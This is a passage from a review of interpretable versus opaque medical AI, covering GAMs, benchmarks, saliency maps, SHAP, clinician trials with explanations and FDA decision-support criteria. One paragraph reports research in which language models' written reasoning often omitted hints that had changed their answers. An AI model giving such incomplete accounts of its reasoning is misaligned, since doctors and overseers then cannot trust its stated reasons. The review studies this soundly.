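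This readability cost little or no accuracy. The table gives AUROCs for pneumonia deaths and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Interpretable? | Deaths from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
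| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The 1990s pneumonia project had two datasets. Caruana's team reused the one on which neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02, so their comparison doesn't show that a GAM would have closed the 0.09 gap on the other.

Reading the curves also has limits. A doctor spots the asthma error because she knows that asthma is dangerous, but the pneumonia model also contains small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, which are harder to judge. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first and that the second might be an artefact. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect, so they looked at the terms that mattered most for three individual patients.

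Ordinary testing would not have caught the asthma error, because the test patients with asthma had received intensive care too. Correcting the curve would probably lower the model's score slightly on that test. A safer model can therefore have slightly lower measured accuracy.

### Why a simple model might exist

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements such as age, blood pressure and test results. She argues that simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones on such data when it is properly prepared.

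One of her examples is COMPAS, a secret tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate. Long forms also invite mistakes. If staff mistype each input 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 inputs is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

A complex model can therefore lose some of its advantage when busy people have to feed it.

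Rudin's general argument is that a limited amount of data can't single out one best model, so many models with quite different forms will be almost equally accurate. She calls this group the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. This isn't guaranteed, and the argument fails for problems that only complicated models can solve. As a rough test, if very different algorithms get similar scores on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and if one algorithm is far ahead, it may not be.

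Finding the simple model can be hard even when it exists. One approach searches for the set of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are so many possible rule sets that searching them requires specialised software. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a points score by hand. A developer who tries a quick logistic regression and finds it worse than a neural network has therefore not shown that an interpretable model must be less accurate.

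### What the benchmarks found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs they concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. A larger benchmark is less favourable to interpretable models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 models on 51 datasets that they had selected by hand from more than 1,000. These cover many fields besides medicine. The interpretable entrant, the Explainable Boosting Machine, is a modern relative of the model that Caruana's team used:

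| Model | Interpretable? | Rating | Average gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | No | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Yes | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | No | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 919 | 30.6% |

The ratings work as they do in chess, so a lead of 240 points means that LightGBM should beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about 80% of datasets. But they don't measure how much a model wins by. The last column does, by giving how much lower the error of the best model on each dataset was, on average. If the Explainable Boosting Machine had an AUROC of 0.85 on some task, a 14.4% reduction in error would bring it to about 0.87. That is a real difference, but it is smaller than the one between the Explainable Boosting Machine and logistic regression, so much of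 the loss of accuracy blamed on interpretability comes from using the oldest interpretable model.

Small datasets, which are common in medicine, may be a growing exception. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. But in TabArena, TabPFNv2, a newer kind of neural network trained in advance on other tables, beat its rivals by a large margin on small datasets. It accepts up to 10,000 training examples and 500 inputs, so the pneumonia data, with 9,847 training patients and 46 inputs, would just fit.

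The accuracy gap is also real when a prediction depends on several inputs in combination. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, have weak kidneys and take a certain second drug. A GAM can add risk for each of these factors, and a GA2M can also add risk for each pair, but neither can represent a danger that appears only when all three are present.

*XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the loss in accuracy from using an interpretable model can vary. It compares opaque and interpretable models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best interpretable model was usually XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to have readable internal features. It matched the best opaque model on one dataset and scored 0.064 lower on another. Logistic regression scored 0.015 lower than the best opaque model on one dataset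 and more than 0.6 lower on another. A method's inventors may test it under more favorable conditions than others would, but the large differences between datasets are hard to dismiss.

A developer can't easily predict which interpretable model will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Some methods were consistently better at predicting a number. But when the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as diseased and healthy, the ranking was not stable, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. Developers of diagnostic tools would therefore have to try several methods.

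### Readable models that disagree

The existence of many equally good models both helps and weakens Rudin's case. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different ways of training a GAM can produce equally accurate models with contradictory curves. One might show risk rising steadily with age while another shows a plateau. A doctor who reads a curve learns exactly what that model does, but may learn little about the disease. *FlagGAM* (2026) warns that the readable rules its method learns may reflect bias or measurement errors and should not be used as diagnostic thresholds without further validation.

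Another risk of very simple models is that they can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly, as Chang's team found with GAMs that used only a few inputs. If a condition affects one patient in 500, leaving it out of a model barely changes the average accuracy but could matter a great deal to that patient.

A model can be interpretable in principle but unreadable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the two-input terms in popular GA2Ms are often so irregular that nobody could check them against medical knowledge. His alternative restricts each of these terms to a simple lopsided hill. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA2Ms. Among interpretable models, then, those that a busy doctor could read may be slightly less accurate than those that specialists call readable.

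### Images, signals and free text

Most AI devices the FDA has authorised analyse images, which benchmarks such as TabArena exclude. A GAM with one curve per pixel would be useless, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image analysis and that interpretability is harder to define there.

Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. To identify a bird, such a network might match the bird's head to the head of a known clay-colored sparrow and its throat to another sparrow's throat. It then adds up the weighted similarities to reach an answer. The matches are part of the calculation, unlike a heat map that a separate program produces afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were derived from.

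A second approach uses concepts, which are features that doctors have names for, such as whether a lump has a ragged edge. The network first estimates these features and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates. A radiologist who thinks the edge is smooth can correct that estimate and see how the diagnosis changes. But the network can't use a pattern nobody has named unless its designers let it bypass the concepts, which would make it partly opaque again.

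*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) goes further than Rudin's earlier article and claims that many such techniques gain interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the most challenging image benchmarks. This is encouraging, but matching an opaque network on benchmark photographs doesn't show that these techniques would match the best commercial bleed detector on scans from a new hospital. The interpretability is also partial. A doctor can see which two patches the network scores as similar, but not why they got that score, because a neural network still calculates it.

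Partial interpretability could still be valuable. Some COVID-19 networks' reliance on the letters in the corners of X-rays might have been obvious immediately if one of their prototypes had been a letter.

Developers can measure familiar features of a signal such as a heart tracing (the heart rate, say, or the length of an interval) and feed them to a GAM. They can do the same with text, as in the readmission model, whose inputs included summaries of doctors' notes. Rudin cites studies of medical records in which logistic regression did as well as deep networks. But a list of features leaves out some of the information in a tracing or a note, and a network that works from the raw data may be able to use it.

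Interpretable models fall short most clearly on open-ended text. No points-based score can read a doctor's question about an unusual patient and reply with a list of possible diagnoses, so a doctor who wants a tool that does this has to use an opaque one.

### Is proof of accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not sacrifice accuracy for interpretability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. An experienced doctor's judgement can be as hard to inspect as an opaque algorithm. Plausible explanations have also often misled medicine. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had a theory behind it. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene in the hope of preventing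 it, and more of them developed the disease than those who took a placebo.

London concludes that regulators should require proof that a system is accurate at a specific task and limit its use to that task. He wants tests on varied datasets, trials that measure patients' outcomes, and regular audits after deployment. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models leave more patients undiagnosed.

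He also argues that the asthma pattern in the pneumonia case is correct if the goal is to predict who will die under current care. In his view, the mistake was to use data on treated patients to decide who needs treatment, and someone could have noticed this without reading any model. This is a good point about asthma, but it helps less with problems nobody has thought of. The 1990s team feared such problems, and the later model's curves for chest pain and heart rate suggest it was right to.

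Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may trust an algorithm's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow it. Four kinds of evidence can establish that reliability:

- tests against known answers and real data
- checks that the results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model
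- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue that transparency only moves the problem, because a program that displays the workings of an opaque algorithm may itself be opaque. Rudin shares their distrust of such programs. But the argument doesn't apply to a GAM, because its curves are the model and don't need a second program to explain them.

Past use can be poor evidence that a model is reliable. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's original sepsis model before outside researchers found how poorly it performed. To judge its reliability, the hospitals would have needed a record of its measured results.

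One reply to the comparison with drugs is that a drug stays the same while software and its surroundings change. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but an algorithm's accuracy can vary between hospitals and change with an update. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge part of this, noting that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, differed between hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. The audits London proposes would help, but they take time, and people can sometimes spot a problem in a readable model before any patient has been harmed.

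The other reply is that doctors owe patients reasons. Durán and Jongsma answer that a doctor needs to explain the options, their risks and her recommendation, not the algorithm. They also argue that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. If an algorithm correctly identifies a premature baby at high risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can explain their decision to the parents without explaining the algorithm. This works less well when the patient asks about the diagnosis itself. A patient who asks why she is at high risk may want to know whether the cause is her weight, which she can change, or her age. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

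Patients benefit from a prediction only through what doctors do with it. With a readable model, a doctor can see which facts the model used and which it left out, so she is less likely to count the same evidence twice. If this helped her catch more errors, that could make up for the model's lower accuracy. In the earlier example, a doctor keeps 95% of an AI's right answers and catches 45% of its mistakes, so she only matches its accuracy of 90%. With a readable model that is right 88% of the time, she would do equally well if she still kept 95% of its right answers and caught 53% of its mistakes. That is a modest improvement, but someone would have to show that readability produces it.

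### What patients and clinicians choose

The pneumonia project is one of the clearest examples of people giving up accuracy for readability. The researchers gave up a lot of accuracy on one dataset, but they were planning a clinical trial and may have feared unknown errors more than a typical doctor would.

Patients may care less about how the algorithm works. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included its reliability, proper training for doctors, better diagnosis and a doctor's continued involvement. They therefore doubt that transparency matters as much for public acceptance as others have suggested. Such studies can identify what patients value, but not how many extra missed cancers they would accept for a model their doctor could understand.

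It is also hard to tell from doctors' behaviour how much they mind opacity. Hundreds of thousands of clinicians have used a language-model assistant, so opacity doesn't deter all of them, but they have no interpretable assistant to choose instead. Hospitals may not get a choice either, because a company can earn more from a secret model than from a points score that anyone could copy. Rudin notes that this gives companies a reason to make their models complicated. Epic's original sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, so hospitals accepted its opacity without gaining the accuracy that a complex model might have offered.

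### Which clinical tasks involve a trade-off?

| Task | Likely cost of interpretability |
|---|---|
| Predicting risk from a table of measurements, such as age and blood tests | Often small, if developers try several modern interpretable models |
| The same, where risk depends on combinations of many inputs | Sometimes large |
| Detecting disease in images | Uncertain; small on some benchmarks of photographs |
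| Reading raw signals, such as heart tracings | Depends on whether the useful patterns are ones that people can name and measure |
| Answering open-ended questions from text | Prohibitive, because no interpretable model can do the job |

For the first two rows, a developer can measure any loss of accuracy by building both an interpretable model and an opaque one and reporting both scores. Rudin proposes requiring this of organisations that introduce opaque models.

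Interpretable models often lose the least accuracy where clinicians need them most. A doctor can't check a risk of 8% by looking at the patient, but such scores often come from tables of measurements, for which an interpretable model may be nearly as accurate. Images are harder for interpretable models, but a radiologist can at least look at the spot that the software marked. The most troublesome tools are those that calculate a future risk directly from an image, such as the five-year breast cancer scores that American guidelines now recommend, because a doctor can neither interpret the model nor see the risk on the mammogram.

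## Do explanations help clinicians judge a recommendation?

The manufacturer of an opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation to each output, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a list of the test results that raised a patient's score. Clinicians generally like these explanations, but far fewer studies have tested whether they help clinicians tell good advice from bad. An explanation can misdescribe the model, and even an accurate one can leave the clinician no better able to judge the answer.

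### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each pixel affects the model's score. The simplest kind calculates how quickly the score S would change if pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter:

∂S ÷ ∂xᵢ.

If an image had only two pixels and the score were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the map would give the first pixel a value of 3 and the second a value of 0.5. A real network's score isn't linear, so its response to a tiny change in one pixel can be a poor guide to how the score would change if the whole area looked different.

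*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from one of the network's last layers. Each value in that layer summarises a patch of the image, so the map is blurry, and a bright area can cover healthy tissue as well as a small lesion.

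LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs them through the diagnostic model, and fits a simpler model to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. Suppose an X-ray gets a pneumonia score of 0.80. Hiding a patch of the right lung lowers the score to 0.35, and hiding a corner of the image lowers it to 0.78. LIME will give the lung patch a weight of roughly 0.45 and the corner about 0.02. These weights apply only to this X-ray and images very similar to it, and they depend on how the software altered the copies.

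SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order. For two inputs, A and B,

credit for A = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(B)],

where v is the model's prediction given only those inputs. Suppose a sepsis model predicts a 5% risk for a patient about whom it has no information. It predicts 10% if the only input is that she has a fever, 15% if the only input is that she has low blood pressure, and 40% with both:

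| Order | Credit for fever | Credit for low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 − 5 = 5 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Blood pressure first | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| Average | 15 | 20 |

The credits add up to 35 points, the difference between 5% and 40%. But the doctor sees only the 15 and the 20, so she can't tell that most of the increase comes from the combination of fever and low blood pressure. A model that always added 15 points for fever and 20 for low blood pressure would have the same explanation for this patient, yet it would give a patient with only a fever a risk of 20% instead of 10%. The credits also don't show whether 40% is correct.

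### Do the explanations reflect the model?

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every part of an image that substantially influences the model's output, and no other part. Nobody can tell whether an explanation map is faithful by looking at it, because a map can look sensible for reasons unrelated to the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of saliency maps. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, which erases what it has learned. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it has to memorise nonsense. A map that explains the original network should change a lot in both tests. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing unchanged maps even when every weight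 was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any trained model. A map that traces a patient's ribs might therefore look convincing merely because ribs have sharp edges.

A map can pass these tests by changing when the network does and still be inaccurate. Later studies compared maps with radiologists' markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, tested seven widely used methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The study found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind people when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape. Grad-CAM also did worse when the model was less confident, which is when a doctor would most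 want a reliable map.

But these comparisons can't show whether the map or the model is at fault. If a map highlights a corner of the X-ray instead of the diseased lung, it may be misrepresenting a good model, or it may be accurately showing that the model relies on a shortcut. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warn that training a network to produce maps that fall on the lesion may not make those maps more faithful to the model. In their work on brain tumours, one measure of faithfulness improved (from 0.73 to 0.78), another got worse (from 0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better), and a third stayed the same.

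A more direct test is to hide part of the image and see whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *Attention Without Grounding* with vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. For most of the models, they covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and compared the patches that affected the answer with those the heat map highlighted. For three versions of Google's MedGemma and a general-purpose model, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17, so the highlighted areas were, if anything, a little less important to the answer than the rest.

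This kind of test can mislead because a grey square makes an X-ray unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the square rather than what it hides. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other ways of filling the patch and never got a positive correlation for these models. Maps from two conventional X-ray classifiers also matched radiologists' markings much better than chance, so the tests can detect a map that falls in the right place.

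### Can a heat map warn of a mistake?

Even a faithful saliency map is of limited use to a doctor unless it looks different when the model is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false, depending on the network and the site, so the study had many errors on which to test the maps.

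The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and how well this separated true flags from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Grad-CAM maps scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the alert threshold, scored between 0.61 and 0.69. Combining the two was never meaningfully better than using confidence alone. LIME and SHAP, which the team tested on smaller samples, did no better than Grad-CAM.

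In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-focused maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, choosing flags by their maps slightly raised the false-flag rate. A doctor who learned there which maps to trust could therefore misjudge maps at another hospital.

Both networks' maps had passed a version of Adebayo's first test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. But Chapagai's measure is too crude to distinguish a map that highlights the diseased lung from one that highlights the heart, which a radiologist can do. Researchers have to show clinicians the maps to find out whether seeing this difference helps them judge a recommendation.

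### Jabbour's experiment with biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states, and randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. According to *The Hospitalist*, each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, which included their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, whether they had heart failure, and whether they had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

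The first two cases had no AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy, which was 73%. The next six had AI predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, as University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unaided 73%, in percentage points:

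| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. The heat maps recovered at most about a fifth of the loss. They made almost as much difference with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased ones (2.2 points). If clinicians had used the maps to recognise the bias, the difference with the biased models should have been far larger.

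The researchers had tried to make the problem obvious by having the biased models' maps highlight areas of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, such as low-density bones in patients over 80. But a clinician had to notice this, work out that the model was responding to age, and decide to ignore its prediction. A web survey with a few cases gives clinicians little practice at reading such maps, and the participants were younger than average. Radiologists might do better, but the participants were the kind of clinicians who treat these patients, and hospitals can't count on them to have specialist training in heat maps.

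Two years before this experiment, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows where in an image the model responded but not what it responded to. A bright area over the lung could reflect a shadow that suggests pneumonia or a difference in image quality in the same place. The doctor has to supply the reason herself, and she is likely to choose one that makes sense to her. The explanation also comes from a second algorithm that makes its own errors, usually at an unknown rate, so it can't confirm that the first is right.

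Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help developers look for problems across many cases. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations this way with the COVID-19 detectors, but they needed a further experiment to confirm what the heat maps suggested, and a doctor assessing a single patient can't run one. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend that doctors rely on thorough validation of the model instead, although validation can't establish whether a particular recommendation is correct.

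### Trials in which explanations helped

The studies in Ud Din's review are more favourable to explanations overall, but not on safety:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against accepting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

Some of the 23 positive results for diagnosis compare an explained AI system with no AI at all, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanation. In one trial, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when a saliency map accompanied the prediction. The review counts this as a positive result, although the map added less than a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. A fairer comparison is between AI with and without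 explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, of which five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

Some of the studies that found explanations helpful also tested only whether clinicians accepted correct advice, not whether they rejected wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all of the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians more willing to agree would have raised their accuracy. A study described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* is more persuasive because it included wrong recommendations. In that study, explanations improved performance on a measure that counted both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

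The two studies with positive safety results in Ud Din's review both used designs meant to stop clinicians from agreeing with the AI too easily, such as contrasting explanations. Ordinary explanations did worse. In one study, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong classifications, and in another, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. In the only trial in the review to test explanations during real patient care, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

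Most of this evidence is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. But the pattern is fairly consistent. Explanations tend to make clinicians more comfortable with AI, and there is little evidence that standard explanations make clinicians better at catching the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

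Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that results differ so much because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system's only output is that the maze can be solved, a person has to solve it to check. If the system also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the software found the route in a different way, so an unfaithful explanation can still be useful.

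Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. People with AI did better than either people or AI alone in all five tests where the explanation let people check the answer. They did not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three they did, but showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation had also worked. The split is striking, although Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves and could see the results. Few of the tests were medical, and one of those, about treating sepsis, was among the failures.

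The stroke case can supply an example that passes. Suppose an assistant warns the treating physician not to give t-PA because the patient took a blood thinner that morning, and links to the nurse's note that recorded it. The physician can open the note in a few seconds and catch the mistake if it describes another patient or a different drug. But a wrong note doesn't prove that t-PA is safe, just as a wrong route drawn through the maze doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

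The SHAP scores for the sepsis model don't give a doctor enough to judge its prediction. She learns that fever added 15 points and low blood pressure 20, but she could already see that the patient had both. She would still have to work out whether an infection was causing them, which is what she wanted help with. The scores could reveal a simpler mistake, such as a mistyped blood pressure, or show that the model was responding to the antibiotics she had just ordered. But the inputs will often be correct and the reasons plausible even when the prediction is wrong, and in those cases the scores don't help her.

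Some explanations help clinicians check one part of a recommendation more than another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied software that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists find errors by checking individual lesions, but it was less useful for checking how the software had derived the stage from those lesions.

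Fok and Weld's theory also gives reason for caution about interpretable models. A published curve shows exactly how a model uses age, but a doctor may still be unable to check the five-year risk it predicts for a patient. They cite research that found no significant difference between the decisions people made with interpretable models and those they made with opaque models that had post-hoc explanations.

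### Written reasons from language models

A language model can explain a recommendation in fluent medical prose, which is easier to read than a heat map and possibly easier to believe. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, most of them not specialist radiologists, to judge an AI system's suggestions about 80 chest X-rays. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw them with no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both the map and the written explanation.

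Written explanations alone made participants rely too much on the AI. Adding a saliency map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format, possibly because the map shows the reader where to look, so she can compare the words with the image.

The quality of the explanation also affected whether participants agreed with the AI. Three radiologists had rated how much accurate information each explanation contained. When the AI was wrong, a poor explanation helped participants notice the error, while an accurate description of the X-ray misled them into agreeing. When the AI was right, a poor explanation made them less likely to agree. Better descriptions of the image could therefore make wrong diagnoses harder to catch, unless the system described the image well only when its diagnosis was also right.

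The most encouraging recent trial is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
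|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 91% when it did not, so the errors apparently didn't deter them.

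Part of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer statistically significant among cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. This second analysis is inconclusive because it leaves out the cases where the format might have mattered most. The trial shows that the form of advice can matter a great deal, and a list of five diagnoses may be particularly risky. But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the explanations did not make them a useful check on the AI in this trial.

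A model's written reasons can also leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old and the questions were not clinical cases, but the same thing could easily happen in a clinic. If a doctor types that she suspects a blood clot, her suspicion may influence the answer even though the stated reasons mention only the patient's symptoms. She might then mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

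In a more extreme medical example, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that one of their models, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the X-ray as with it 99.1% of the time. If such a model's output attributed a pneumonia diagnosis to a shadow in the left lung, the shadow might be real, but it would probably have had little to do with the diagnosis.

Under Fok and Weld's theory, the doctor could still use that sentence, because she can look for the shadow. Citations can help in the same way. If an assistant states a drug's maximum dose and links to the official prescribing information, she can check the number without knowing how the model produced it. But a citation is useful only if she opens it. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) found that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from the sources it cited.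 A doctor who trusts a statement just because it has a link would be worse off than one who saw no link and stayed suspicious.

Sources are also more useful for checking facts than judgements. A doctor can follow a link to confirm that a trial found a drug effective, but she also needs to know whether her patient resembles the people in the trial and whether the assistant left out another trial that found the opposite. To check for omitted trials, she would have to search the literature herself.

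### Could a duty to follow AI depend on these explanations?

Berz would require doctors to follow an AI system's advice only if its output was interpretable, because transparency should enable "informed, context-sensitive judgments". Current post-hoc explanations mostly don't do this well enough. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw heat maps with the biased models' advice still did much worse than they had without AI. If a heat map met Berz's condition, those clinicians could have had a legal duty to take that advice seriously and to justify departing from it.

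The extra information that Berz suggests showing would only partly help. A list of the features behind a result can expose a wrong or unsuitable input, but usually can't confirm the prediction. An estimate of uncertainty looks more promising, since the model's confidence identified errors better than its heat maps did in Chapagai's study. But confidence was still a weak guide, and the networks' alert thresholds did not transfer well between hospitals. For example, one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% at the hospital where it was trained to 0.8% at Stanford. A warning that the patient is unlike those in the training data would give the doctor reason to be cautious, but the absence of a warning wouldn't show that the advice was right.

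A weak requirement could also worsen the doctor's legal position. The patient's lawyer could show the jury a heat map with a bright spot in the wrong place and ask why the doctor hadn't noticed it. Most of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment would have had trouble answering, even though the researchers designed the maps to make the problem obvious.

Courts and guideline panels could instead ask for evidence that clinicians who see the explanation reject more of the tool's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice. A manufacturer could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to see the tool's output with or without the explanation, as Jabbour's team did. Some tools might pass, especially those that point to something clinicians can look at. For a risk score that clinicians can't check, a better explanation may not exist, and the case for following the score would have to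 rest on how well the tool has performed in similar patients.

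## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

Regulators mostly ask developers for information about the tool, which is easier to provide than a trial of its explanations. How useful that information is depends as much on who receives it as on what it contains. A description of the training data may help a hospital decide whether to buy a bleed detector, but it is little help to a radiologist with a few minutes to read one scan.

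### The American test for software that needs no FDA review

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
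2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

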